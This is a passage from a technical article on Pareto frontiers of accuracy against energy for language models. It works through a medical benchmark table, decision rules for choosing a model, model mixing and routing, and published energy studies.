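| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 51.18 | 60.87 | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 69.59 | 69.59 | None (frontier) |
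| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 68.56 | 69.59 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46 | 55.15 | 69.59 | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 69.06 | 69.59 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 67.13 | 69.59 | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Qwen3-14B | 77 | 74.73 | 74.73 | None (frontier) |

The frontier consists of the three Llamas and Qwen3-14B. Sudhi and colleagues call frontier models "dominant", which is misleading, because a model can be on the frontier without dominating any other. Qwen3-14B is on the frontier because it is the most accurate of the 13 models, but it dominates none of the others because it also uses the most energy.

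Dominance ranks only 17 of the 78 model pairs. The other 61 aren't ties, and treating them as ties leads to contradictions. For example, dominance ranks neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Qwen3-8B against Qwen3-14B. If unranked models were equally good, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B would be equally good, but Llama-3.1-8B is more accurate and uses 28 Wh less.

Whether a model is on the frontier depends on which other models are in the set. Sudhi and colleagues also tested each model after extra medical training, and nine of the resulting 26 entries are on their frontier. The original Qwen3-14B is not among them, because the trained version of Qwen3-8B reached 76.89% with 64 Wh. Adding models can only push others off the frontier, but removing one can let others on. For example, without Llama-3.1-8B in the table, both Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B would join. Readers therefore need the list of tested models to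 interpret a published frontier.

### What the frontier is not

A fitted trend line gives the typical accuracy at each level of energy, while the frontier marks the best. Fitting a straight line to the 13 models by least squares gives

accuracy = 33.8 + 0.58 × energy in Wh

Five of the nine dominated models lie above this line, and Qwen3-4B is more than 11 points above it. Qwen3-14B, which is on the frontier because it is the most accurate model, lies nearly 4 points below the line. A model's position relative to the trend therefore doesn't show whether it is on the frontier.

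The convex hull joins frontier models with straight lines and drops any that fall beneath them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares the accuracy and cost of AI agents, draws the hull because a user can pick between two agents at random and get an average accuracy and cost between theirs. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) also requires its frontiers to be convex.

The AI industry also uses "frontier" in an unrelated sense, calling the most capable models "frontier models". Llama-3.2-1B is on the Pareto frontier despite having the third-lowest accuracy in the table, and Gemma-2-9B is off it despite having the third-highest.

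Some papers draw a frontier of energy against time, with no accuracy axis. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* does this for one model and one task, where each point is a configuration, such as a particular batch size. It then recommends the configuration that uses the least energy within the user's time limit. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which builds on that benchmark, identifies batch size as the main control, because larger batches save energy but slow each request. The hardware limits the batch size. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, one H100 GPU could handle a batch of at most 64, but two could handle 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy fell by 68%.

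### Drawing it

The frontier of a finite set should look like a staircase. Let b be the most energy that a user will spend on the run. The best accuracy available is

best(b) = the highest a(M) among models with e(M) ≤ b

The highest accuracy achievable within an energy budget b stays flat as b grows until the budget reaches the next frontier model, and then it jumps. For the medical questions, it is 40.69% from 12 Wh, 60.87% from 22 Wh, 69.59% from 38 Wh and 74.73% from 77 Wh. No model in the set can answer the questions with less than 12 Wh.

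Many plots join the frontier points with diagonal lines instead. A diagonal from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B passes through about 65% at 30 Wh, but the best single model within that budget scores 60.87%. Diagonals can also make a good model look bad. A new model that scored 63% with 30 Wh would belong on the frontier, because no model in the table would dominate it, yet its point would sit below the diagonal.

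Plotting energy on a logarithmic axis doesn't change which models are on the frontier, because taking logarithms keeps the energy figures in the same order, but it does change how the trade-off looks. On a linear axis, the slope between two models is the points of accuracy gained per extra watt-hour. This is 2.0 from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B and 0.13 from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-14B, a fifteenfold drop. On a logarithmic axis, the slope is the points gained per doubling of energy, which only falls from 23 to 5. The gap between 38 and 77 Wh also looks about as wide as the gap between 12 and 22 Wh, although it is almost four times as many watt-hours. A reader glancing at a logarithmic plot can easily conclude that the last few points of accuracy took less energy than they did.

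A linear energy axis is sometimes impractical. In the AI Energy Score results, SmolLM3-3B uses 18 Wh per 1,000 queries without reasoning and 12,791 Wh with it. On a linear axis 15 cm wide, every model below 100 Wh would fall within roughly the first millimetre. A logarithmic axis is the sensible choice there, as long as it is clearly labelled and the watt-hours are printed beside the frontier models.

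### What it leaves open

Choosing a model from the frontier still depends on the user's preferences. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish between methods that require those preferences before the search, which lead to a single best option, and methods that present the trade-offs first and leave the preferences until afterwards. Frontier reporting is the second kind, and Harada and colleagues accordingly call Pareto analysis a "decision-support tool". *The Cost of AI-Assisted Coding* (2024), which plots frontiers for models that write and repair code, overstates what the method does when it describes it as identifying the models with the best balance between energy and accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B is on the frontier for the medical questions because it uses the least energy, although it gets most of them wrong.

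The frontier also doesn't show how far behind an excluded model is. Qwen3-4B uses 2 Wh more than Llama-3.1-8B and is one point less accurate. Gemma-3-1B uses 1 Wh more than Llama-3.2-3B and is 34 points less accurate. The frontier excludes both without distinguishing between them, which is why Sudhi and colleagues supplement it with a score. Someone with another reason to prefer Qwen3-4B, such as its licence or its command of a particular language, would lose very little by choosing it. Plotting the excluded models too, for example in a paler colour, lets the reader see these gaps.

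### Ties

In the table, Llama-3.2-3B dominates Qwen3-0.6B only because both energy figures round to 22 Wh. Sudhi and colleagues also published rescaled energy values with more digits, which imply that Qwen3-0.6B used about 0.2 Wh less. With these values, no model dominates Qwen3-0.6B, and the table's frontier has five models instead of four. Sudhi and colleagues evidently used these values, because their count of nine frontier models out of 26 is correct only if it includes Qwen3-0.6B.

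A difference of about 1% in energy therefore decides whether a model 12 points less accurate than its neighbour appears on the frontier. A slightly warmer chip could reverse that energy difference. Rounding to whole watt-hours gives the more useful answer here, although any rounding rule will be arbitrary in some cases. A report should state the precision it used, because readers who recompute the frontier from a rounded table may get a different one.

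Definitions also differ on ties. Emmerich and Deutz call an option weakly efficient if no other option is strictly better on every measure. With both models at 22 Wh, Qwen3-0.6B is weakly efficient but not on the frontier. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* excludes a configuration only if another has both lower energy and lower time. Read literally, this is a test for weak efficiency, so it would keep tied options like Qwen3-0.6B.

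If two models have the same accuracy and energy use, neither dominates the other, so both can be on the frontier. The three-step procedure would wrongly discard the one it reaches second. Keeping any model that matches the last kept model on both figures fixes this.

### One winner, or almost no losers

Sometimes a single model is best on both measures. In the tests by Harada and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 48.8% of 164 programming problems, more than any other model. With eight processor cores available, it also used the least energy, 0.056 Wh per problem, so it dominates the other five models and the frontier for accuracy and energy per problem is a single point.

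Harada and colleagues nevertheless list two models on the frontier for this test, because they measure energy per token and also compare time per token and memory. TinyLlama solved only 2.4% of the problems and used more energy per problem than Qwen2.5, but it wrote nearly twice as many tokens, so it used less energy per token. It also needed less memory. Measuring energy per token can therefore put a model that solves very few problems on the frontier, even when another model solves more of them with less energy.

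Adding measures generally makes dominance rarer. Suppose that there are m measures, that they are independent of each other and that there are no ties. Model A beats model B on each measure with probability 1/2, so it wins on all m with probability 1/2^m. The same is true of B, so the chance that one of them dominates the other is

2 × 1/2^m = 1/2^(m−1)

This is 50% for two measures, 12.5% for four and 1.6% for seven. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues derived this formula in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) and also computed the frontiers of artificial optimisation problems. Fewer than 5% of the options were on the frontier with two measures, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. Emmerich and Deutz conclude that a frontier over many measures often leaves too many options to help anyone decide, and that users then have to supply more information about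 their preferences.

Real measures are rarely independent. When two measures improve together, the second adds little. Harada and colleagues found that time per token, memory and energy per token all rise closely with model size, so their frontiers over four measures contain exactly the models that accuracy and energy per token alone would select. When measures conflict, dominance becomes rarer. Larger models tend to be more accurate but use more energy, so dominance ranks only 22% of the pairs in the medical table, compared with the 50% that the formula predicts.

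Accuracy can be more than one measure. Sudhi and colleagues report a separate score for each of the four medical test sets, and if each score is treated as its own measure alongside energy, eight of the 13 models are on the frontier instead of four. Averaging the scores avoids this but requires choosing weights. The published averages match a formula that counts the MMLU score six times and the other three scores once each. If all four counted equally, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B would join the frontier, making seven. The frontier can therefore depend heavily on how researchers weight the tests, even though it doesn't require them to weigh accuracy against energy.

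## Choosing a model from the frontier

With energy rounded to whole watt-hours, four of the 13 original models in the medical test are on the frontier: Llama-3.2-1B (12 Wh for the run, 40.69% correct), Llama-3.2-3B (22 Wh, 60.87%), Llama-3.1-8B (38 Wh, 69.59%) and Qwen3-14B (77 Wh, 74.73%). With more precise energy values, Qwen3-0.6B is also on the frontier, but the examples below leave it out because it is 12 percentage points less accurate than Llama-3.2-3B and uses almost as much energy. Users can choose among the four with several decision rules, which differ in what the user has to know beforehand.

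### Accuracy floors and energy budgets

An accuracy floor is the lowest accuracy a user will accept for a task. The user picks the model that uses the least energy among those that meet the floor. With a floor of 65%, that model is Llama-3.1-8B. With a floor of 75%, no model qualifies. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Lawrence and Paleyes, 2026) gives the example of a developer whose recommender system must satisfy 90% of users, and who picks the most efficient configuration that does.

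Small changes in the accuracy floor can have large effects on energy use. Raising the floor from 69% to 70% changes the selected model from Llama-3.1-8B, which uses 38 Wh, to Qwen3-14B, which uses 77 Wh. Llama-3.1-8B misses 70% by less than half a point, and the standard error of its accuracy is about three points, so a different set of questions could easily have put it above the floor. Unless a regulation or contract sets the floor, it makes sense to check how much energy lowering it by one or two points would save.

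With an energy budget, the user instead picks the most accurate model that stays within the budget, which they can read off the frontier's staircase. A budget of 30 Wh gives Llama-3.2-3B, and 50 Wh gives Llama-3.1-8B. This suits a battery-powered device or a server with a fixed power supply. Both rules ignore part of the information on the frontier. With a budget of 75 Wh, the user would still get Llama-3.1-8B and would not see that raising the budget by 2 Wh would add five points of accuracy.

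Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, apply a floor to training. They count the gradient-descent steps (small adjustments to a model's parameters) that a method needs to reach an acceptable accuracy with 99% probability, restarting from scratch if necessary. If a single run succeeds with probability P, the number of runs needed is

runs = log(1 − 0.99) / log(1 − P), rounded up

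A method that reaches the accuracy floor half the time needs seven runs, while one that always ends just short of it never succeeds, even if their average accuracy is the same. The number of steps is only a rough guide to energy use, because each step takes far more energy for a large model than for a small one.

### An explicit exchange rate

A user can also state an exchange rate λ, the points of accuracy they would give up to save one watt-hour, and pick the model with the highest value of

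accuracy − λ × energy

At λ = 0.3, Llama-3.1-8B gets 69.59 − 0.3 × 38 = 58.2. Llama-3.2-3B gets 54.3, Qwen3-14B 51.6 and Llama-3.2-1B 37.1. The choice changes when λ passes one of the slopes between neighbouring models:

| Step along the frontier | Extra energy (Wh) | Extra accuracy (points) | Points per Wh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20.18 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 8.72 | 0.54 |
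| Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-14B | 39 | 5.14 | 0.13 |

Qwen3-14B is therefore best for a user whose exchange rate is below 0.13, Llama-3.1-8B from 0.13 to 0.54, Llama-3.2-3B from 0.54 to 2.02, and Llama-3.2-1B above 2.02. These rates are based on the energy used in one run through the whole test, so the same preference would correspond to a different rate if energy were reported per question.

Few people know their exchange rate between energy and accuracy, but they can use the slopes of the frontier to see what rate a choice implies. Someone who picks Llama-3.1-8B over Qwen3-14B in effect values saving 39 Wh more than gaining five points of accuracy on several thousand medical questions.

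### The cost of a wrong answer

One way to weigh accuracy against energy use is to convert both to money. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that a frontier can't show whether a cheap, error-prone model is better than an expensive, accurate one. They add up the dollar costs of running a model and of its mistakes, delays and unanswered questions. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models did better on this measure than the others once a mistake cost more than $0.01. They conclude that people automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available, because errors are likely to cost far more than running it.

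The case for the more accurate model is even stronger among the medical models. Moving from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-14B takes 39 Wh more, or 59 Wh at the average PUE of 1.52. At an assumed price of $0.20 per kWh, that costs about 1.2 cents. Sudhi and colleagues list 4,862 test questions, so a gain of five points in accuracy means roughly 250 fewer wrong answers. Qwen3-14B is therefore worth its extra electricity if a wrong answer costs more than about $0.00005. At the world average carbon intensity, the extra emissions are 26 g, or a tenth of a gram per wrong answer avoided. More questions wouldn't change these per-answer figures, because energy use and errors both grow in proportion to the number of questions.

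This calculation leaves out the price of the hardware and is based mostly on multiple-choice questions, which take very little energy to answer. If the more accurate model used an extra 10 Wh per question, as a model that writes long reasoning might, a mistake would have to cost about 6 cents for the five-point gain in accuracy to be worth the electricity. The low-energy models make most sense when mistakes cost little, when the accuracy gap is small, or when the larger model doesn't fit on the user's device.

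### The knee

Some users would rather not state a preference and instead look for the "knee" or "elbow" of the frontier, the model after which extra energy adds much less accuracy. But the knee's position depends on how the plot is drawn.

If the knee is defined as the model where the frontier turns through the largest angle, its location depends on the unit of energy. With energy in watt-hours and accuracy in points, the line turns by 35 degrees at Llama-3.2-3B and by 21 degrees at Llama-3.1-8B, so the knee is Llama-3.2-3B. With energy in kilowatt-hours, every slope is a thousand times steeper and all three segments are nearly vertical. The turns are then 0.08 degrees at Llama-3.2-3B and 0.33 degrees at Llama-3.1-8B, so the knee is Llama-3.1-8B.

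Another definition of the knee is the model farthest above a straight line between the two ends of the frontier. Changing units doesn't affect the result, but switching to a logarithmic energy axis does. With both axes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the knee on a linear energy axis is Llama-3.1-8B, which is 0.45 above the line, compared with 0.44 for Llama-3.2-3B. On a logarithmic axis, the knee is Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.27 compared with 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B.

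Choosing the knee therefore still implies an exchange rate between accuracy and energy, here either 0.13 to 0.54 or 0.54 to 2.02, but the rate is determined by the plotting software rather than by the person choosing the model.

### Mixing two models

So far, one model has answered every question. A user with two models can also split the questions between them at random and reach, on average, any point on the straight line between them, as on a convex hull. To meet an energy budget B between two models that use e₁ and e₂ (the larger), the user sends the lower-energy model this share of the questions:

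share = (e₂ − B) / (e₂ − e₁)

With a budget of 36 Wh split between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the 3B model's share of the workload is (38 − 36) / (38 − 22) = 12.5%. The average accuracy is 0.125 × 60.87 + 0.875 × 69.59 = 68.5%.

This shows a weakness of the frontier. Sudhi and colleagues fine-tuned each model by giving it extra medical training, after which Qwen3-1.7B scored 62.23% using 36 Wh. It is on the frontier because none of the 26 original and fine-tuned entries dominates it, but the mixture is six points more accurate for the same energy.

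In optimisation, a point like Qwen3-1.7B is called "unsupported" because no exchange rate λ gives it the highest score. The mixture of the two Llamas uses the same energy and is more accurate, so it scores higher whatever λ is. The mixture's score is an average of the two Llamas' scores, so one of them must score at least as high as the mixture. Three of the nine frontier entries are unsupported: Qwen3-1.7B, the original Qwen3-0.6B and the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The other six form the convex hull.

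An accuracy floor can select an unsupported model. With a floor of 62%, the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B is the lowest-energy entry that qualifies. But sending 13% of the questions to Llama-3.1-8B and the rest to Llama-3.2-3B also averages 62% accuracy and uses less energy, 24 Wh.

*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes random mixing as a strong baseline, but its procedure mixes the two nearest models on the Pareto frontier. With a budget of 36 Wh, that would send every question to Qwen3-1.7B. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by mixing only models on the convex hull. Once mixing is possible, choosing by budget and choosing by exchange rate lead to the same choices. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that an exchange rate exists for any budget in the available range. For 36 Wh it is 0.54, the rate at which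 the two Llamas tie.

Mixing isn't always practical, because both models have to be in memory. A phone that can hold a model with 1.7 billion parameters may have no room for one with 8 billion. Sudhi and colleagues suggest the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B for small devices. An average can also be the wrong target. If a hospital's 62% floor is meant to protect each patient, a mix that meets it on average doesn't protect the patients whose questions go to the weaker model.

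### Routing by question

Unlike a random split, a router reads each question and tries to send it to the lowest-energy model that will answer it correctly. Many routers apply an exchange rate to each question. *GreenServ* (2026) combines accuracy and energy in one weighted score, and *R2-Router* (2026) uses (1 − λ) × quality − λ × cost, which gives the same choices as an exchange rate of λ / (1 − λ).

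The potential gain is large because models fail on different questions. In *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a school-level maths problem. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B solved it with 82 J and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 8B solved it with 2,864 J, while Llama 3.1 8B used 638 J and got it wrong.

Routers have captured little of this gain. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten methods over 33 models and finds that most perform about the same, and that several, including commercial ones, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes its average scores as 68.0 for the best single model and 71.9 for the best router. A perfect router, which always picked the best model for each query, would have reached 91.6.

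Hu and colleagues propose that a router is only useful if it beats random mixing along the convex hull. The routers that Siddiqui and colleagues trained don't meet this standard. They trained a small language model to choose among nine models, using measured GPU energy, and tested it on 913 questions. Their most accurate router in the main comparison got 60.9% with 1,692 J per question. Sending every question to Qwen2.5-7B got 64.0% with 282 J, and that model dominates every router they trained in that comparison. The energy figures also exclude the energy the router itself uses.

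They reply that Qwen2.5-7B scores only 26.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, one of the seven benchmarks, and that the question is whether a router can distribute the work sensibly. The low score is a fair reason not to rely on Qwen2.5-7B alone. But they also report a fixed "medium" model that scored 79.1% using 4,128 J. Sending a random 37% of the questions to that model and the rest to Qwen2.5-7B would use the same 1,692 J as their router and average about 69.5% accuracy.

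A fixed table that assigns one model to each type of task may capture most of the achievable gain. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models on 294 questions, twice. Only 29 questions offered a reliable gain, meaning that the best single model got them wrong and some other model got them right both times. A fixed table captured 21 of the 29. The table Lee adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) suggests a similar division by subject, based on energy, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama for the humanities, natural sciences and economics, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama for mathematics, engineering and computer science. For the harder subjects, the larger Llama was about as accurate as the smaller one writing out its reasoning, or more accurate,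 and used 40–60% less energy.

### One model, many points

A single model can also appear at many places on a plot, because its energy use depends on how someone runs it. In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) counted about 9.37 trillion valid combinations of text-generation settings in one popular software library, even after reducing each numerical setting to a few values. Nobody can measure them all, so people have to choose which ones to try.

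One way to choose among configurations that differ little in accuracy is to set a time limit, as *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* does. For a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, the limit might be 100 milliseconds per token, or about 7.5 words a second, faster than most people read. The recommended configuration takes 77 milliseconds and uses 44% less energy than the fastest one. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a limit of 5 seconds per image, the recommended configuration takes 3.63 seconds and saves 21% of the energy. The right kind of limit depends on the use. Someone reading a chat needs a steady stream of words, but code is often useless until complete, so the limit for code should apply to the whole answer.

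When the settings also change accuracy, a search has to find the frontier itself. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues built a tool, ECOpt, that does this with Bayesian optimisation. It measures a few designs spread across the range of possibilities and fits a statistical model that predicts the accuracy and efficiency of untried designs, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the designs predicted to push the frontier outwards the most, updates the predictions and repeats.

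One ECOpt experiment used small image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. It tested 200 of 7,680 possible designs in 61 minutes and found seven on the frontier. The most accurate design reached 76.09% and processed 20.12 images per joule, while the most efficient reached 47.17% and processed 22.84. Giving up 29 points of accuracy therefore saves only 12% of the energy, so almost any plausible weighting of accuracy against energy would favour the most accurate design, even though the frontier lists seven.

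Choosing the model usually matters more than choosing its settings. *Attention to Detail* tested five models with all twelve combinations of three settings in vLLM, a widely used program for running LLMs: how the GPU computes attention (the step that relates each token to the others), whether to reuse work on repeated prompt openings, and whether to process long prompts in pieces. Each combination ran 30 times per task. On a programming task, the frontier for energy, latency and accuracy contained eleven configurations of four models:

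| Model | Energy for the task (Wh) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1–3.4 | 48–49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.5 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1–5.4 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5–14.9 | 65–66 |

Changing the settings shifts each model only a little, while switching models changes energy use by up to a factor of nearly five. Llama-3.1-8B is on the frontier only because it answers slightly faster than Qwen3-4B, which dominates it on accuracy and energy. Across all the tasks, however, the settings changed a model's median energy by up to 39%. On a test with very long prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 37–43% with one attention method and 20–35% with the other two, although all three should compute the same result. The study also left out batch size, which can matter far more than the settings it tested.

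### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Inference energy leaves out what it took to create a model. For a fine-tuned model, the number of test runs needed to recover that energy is

break-even runs = fine-tuning energy / (energy per run of the alternative − energy per run of the fine-tuned model)

Fine-tuning raised the energy per run for 12 of the 13 medical models. The exception, Qwen3-8B, went from 66 to 64 Wh. So fine-tuning can save energy mainly by letting a small model replace a larger one.

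Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 74.21% with 54 Wh, almost matching the original Qwen3-14B, which scored 74.73% with 77 Wh. Fine-tuning it took 1,071 Wh and saves 23 Wh per run of the test set, so it takes 47 runs to recover that energy. Sudhi and colleagues give the size of the test set as 4,862 questions in one place and 3,773 in another, which puts the break-even point at roughly 175,000 to 225,000 questions. Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B is more accurate than the original Qwen3-14B, at 76.89%, but it saves only 13 Wh per run and took 1,986 Wh to fine-tune, so it breaks even after 153 runs, or about 575,000 to 745,000 questions. Both break-even points assume that the first attempt at fine-tuning worked.

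A user can include fine-tuning energy in the frontier by dividing it by the expected number of runs and adding the result to the energy per run. For ten runs, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B uses 161 Wh per run, and the original Qwen3-14B dominates it. For 100 runs, the fine-tuned model uses 65 Wh per run and is back on the frontier.

The same calculation applies to the energy spent searching for good settings. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues used ECOpt to find the most efficient batch size for Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. The search used 18.61 Wh and arrived at 831 requests at a time, which produced 2.67 tokens per joule. They calculate that this setting saved as much energy as the search used after 4,802 tokens, but they compare it with processing one request at a time, which a busy service would hardly ever do. Every other batch size in their results gave at least about 2.45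 tokens per joule. Compared with the least efficient of those, it would take about two million tokens to save the energy used by the search.

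## What published accuracy and energy frontiers show

Besides the medical test, researchers have plotted accuracy against energy or emissions for image classifiers, German administrative documents, code completion and AI agents. Three patterns recur in these plots: the last few points of accuracy often take a lot of energy, most models are off the frontier, and the models on it vary by task. The weight each pattern deserves depends on which models the researchers tested and whether they measured or estimated energy.

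### Image classifiers

In 2023, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia plotted the training emissions of 95 models, including 30 translation models, 11 models that find names in text, 10 that answer questions, and 35 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They estimated energy use from the hardware's maximum rated power.

On ImageNet, the two most accurate models also emitted the most, but the third-largest emitter reached only 76%. The other three tasks showed no clear link between emissions and accuracy. Differences between electricity grids don't explain this, because plots of accuracy against energy looked much the same. Extra energy may still help with translation or question answering, but these samples are poorly suited to showing it. Two of them have only about ten models each, and the translation plot mixes two language pairs, one with almost four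 times as much training data as the other. Most of the models were also close to the best of their time, so their accuracy varied little.

Yang and Armour's earlier study of image models, which preceded their work on LLMs, had a much larger sample. In *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024) measured the inference energy of 1,200 ImageNet classifiers on two GPUs, an A100 and the newer H100. They ran each model with both standard PyTorch and NVIDIA's TensorRT, which optimises models for NVIDIA chips, and doubled the batch size until the GPU ran out of memory. They argue that running one image at a time would favour large models, since small ones leave most of the chip idle.

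Energy per image varied by a factor of about 10,000. The best accuracy rose steeply at first and then hardly at all:

| Energy per image (lowest = 1) | Best accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | Errors per 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | | 60 |
| 10 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 87 | 7 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | about 90 | negligible | about 10 |

Going from 1 to 10 units of energy adds 40 points of accuracy for 9 extra units, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 3 points for 900 extra units, which is about 1,300 times as much energy per point. The difference looks smaller when measured in errors, because the step from 80% to 87% accuracy removes about a third of the errors and the step from 87% to 90% removes almost a quarter of those left.

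Yang and colleagues also fitted a curve to the frontier and extended it to 100% accuracy, which gave an estimate of 207 MWh to classify a single image. This estimate is best read as an illustration of how flat the curve is, because the fit has no data near that point and the curve may not continue in the same way.

Grouping the models by year of publication shows that new models kept raising accuracy at the high-energy end of the frontier and, less steadily, reduced energy use at the low-accuracy end. The frontier moved least in the middle, where a model would be both fairly accurate and fairly energy-efficient.

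*AI-CARE* (Santosh, Baride and Rizk, 2026), a smaller study, reports the same flattening, but its design makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers trained several types of image classifier on five datasets, from handwritten digits to a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They added the carbon from training and inference, using a fixed 400 g/kWh, so their carbon axis shows energy in different units. On CIFAR-100, a 100-category version of CIFAR-10, deeper networks were only marginally more accurate than compact ones and emitted several times as much carbon.

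Santosh and colleagues trained every model for ten passes through the data with identical settings. Deep networks often need more, so the test probably understates what they can do. The study also adds training and inference together, so the total depends on the experiment's ratio of one to the other. A classifier that processed millions of images would have a very different total. The plots put all five datasets on the same axes, but only comparisons within a dataset are meaningful, because a model that reads digits can't replace one that recognises photographs. The study also combines accuracy and carbon into a single score.

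### The last points of accuracy

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 LLMs on work that civil servants do: summarising documents, answering questions about them and listing their topics. All the authors work at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company. They used EcoLogits to estimate energy per query from each model's size and the number of tokens it generated.

Mistral Large 3 had the highest summarisation score, 0.780 on a scale from 0 to 1, and used 57.8 Wh per query. GPT-4o mini scored 0.770 and used 2.12 Wh per query. Mistral Large 3 therefore scored 0.010 higher but used 27.3 times as much energy.

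The ratio is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o mini, and EcoLogits has to use an assumed one. Outside estimates range from 8 to 28 billion parameters. But the broader point doesn't depend on GPT-4o mini. Phi-4, an open Microsoft model with at most 20 billion parameters, also scored 0.770, while Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters.

The way summaries are scored gives a better reason to doubt the gain of 0.010. The summarisation score is the average of four measures. One is the share of the summary written in German, which hardly separates the good models because most models score close to 1. Another comes from GPT-4o mini, which judges whether each summary's claims are correct, including its own. Dalerci and colleagues tested whether their judges favoured their own output and found no significant sign of it. Still, a score that doesn't distinguish well between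 good models will make the top of the frontier flat whatever the models are like. Dalerci and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks may be too easy to show what reasoning models can do.

Tasks for AI agents are much harder, which leaves more room for better models to stand out. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, maintains an index of 2,157 long, multi-step tasks from finance, law, healthcare and programming. *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) estimates the energy that 16 open models would use for the whole index, also with EcoLogits. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 57%, and would use about 1,700 kWh, nearly two months of electricity for an average US home. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4 points lower and would use about 140 kWh. Kimi K3 would therefore use about 12 times as much energy for the extra 4 points, or roughly 790 Wh per task compared with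 65 Wh.

*HoliBench*, a toolkit from the University of California, Los Angeles, measured energy instead of estimating it. One experiment plots 15 combinations of model and numerical precision that summarised news articles on one NVIDIA A5000 GPU. The frontier bends at about 80% accuracy, and each extra point above that took more than ten times as much energy as a point below it. The accuracy is normalised, so 80% doesn't mean that four in five summaries were correct. The position of the bend is approximate because each combination ran on only 100 articles.

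In *Green AI: Cost of LLM-Based Code Completion* (2026), Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor measured the GPU energy used by 25 open models, with roughly 1 to 20 billion parameters, on an A100. In one of their two tests, the model fills in lines removed from a program, and the program is then run to check whether it works. This test has 340 tasks in Python, 355 in Java and 343 in Rust.

They drew their frontiers with energy per generated token, but they also list the energy for all the tasks in each language. They give these totals for 24 models in full precision, meaning 16-bit numbers. The frontiers for total energy are short:

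| Language | Model | Energy for all tasks (Wh) | Tasks solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 16.6 | 57.0 |
| Python | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 31.0 | 73.6 |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.2 | 88.2 |
| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 15.5 | 65.1 |
| Java | Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 68.2 |
| Java | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 32.5 | 89.3 |
| Rust | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 15.4 | 54.8 |
| Rust | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 31.5 | 78.1 |

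In each language, the most accurate model used only about twice as much energy as the model that used the least, and it solved 23 to 31 percentage points more of the tasks. The models that used the most energy weren't the most accurate, so the frontier has no high-energy tail. Granite-Code-20B, for example, used 167 Wh in Python and solved 64% of the tasks.

Measuring energy per token instead of in total also changes the comparison here. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the compressed version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B leads that of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in Python but uses nearly twice as much energy per token. The ratio is the same for the full-precision versions, at 3.10 J against 1.58 J, yet their total energy differs by less than 1% because Qwen wrote about half as many tokens. As in the tests by Harada and colleagues, a per-token frontier would also include a model that solved very few tasks,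 in this case DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which solved 6%.

Diminishing returns at the high-accuracy end of the frontier are common, but they depend on which models are compared. They are steep when the most accurate models have hundreds of billions of parameters. In a set of small models of different ages and quality, the most accurate model can easily use fairly little energy too.

### Most models are off the frontier

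Of the 39 models Dalerci and colleagues tested, six were on the frontier for summarisation, four for question answering and two for topic extraction. For each task, the other 33 to 37 models used more energy than another model that performed at least as well. At first sight, this suggests most models are a poor choice.

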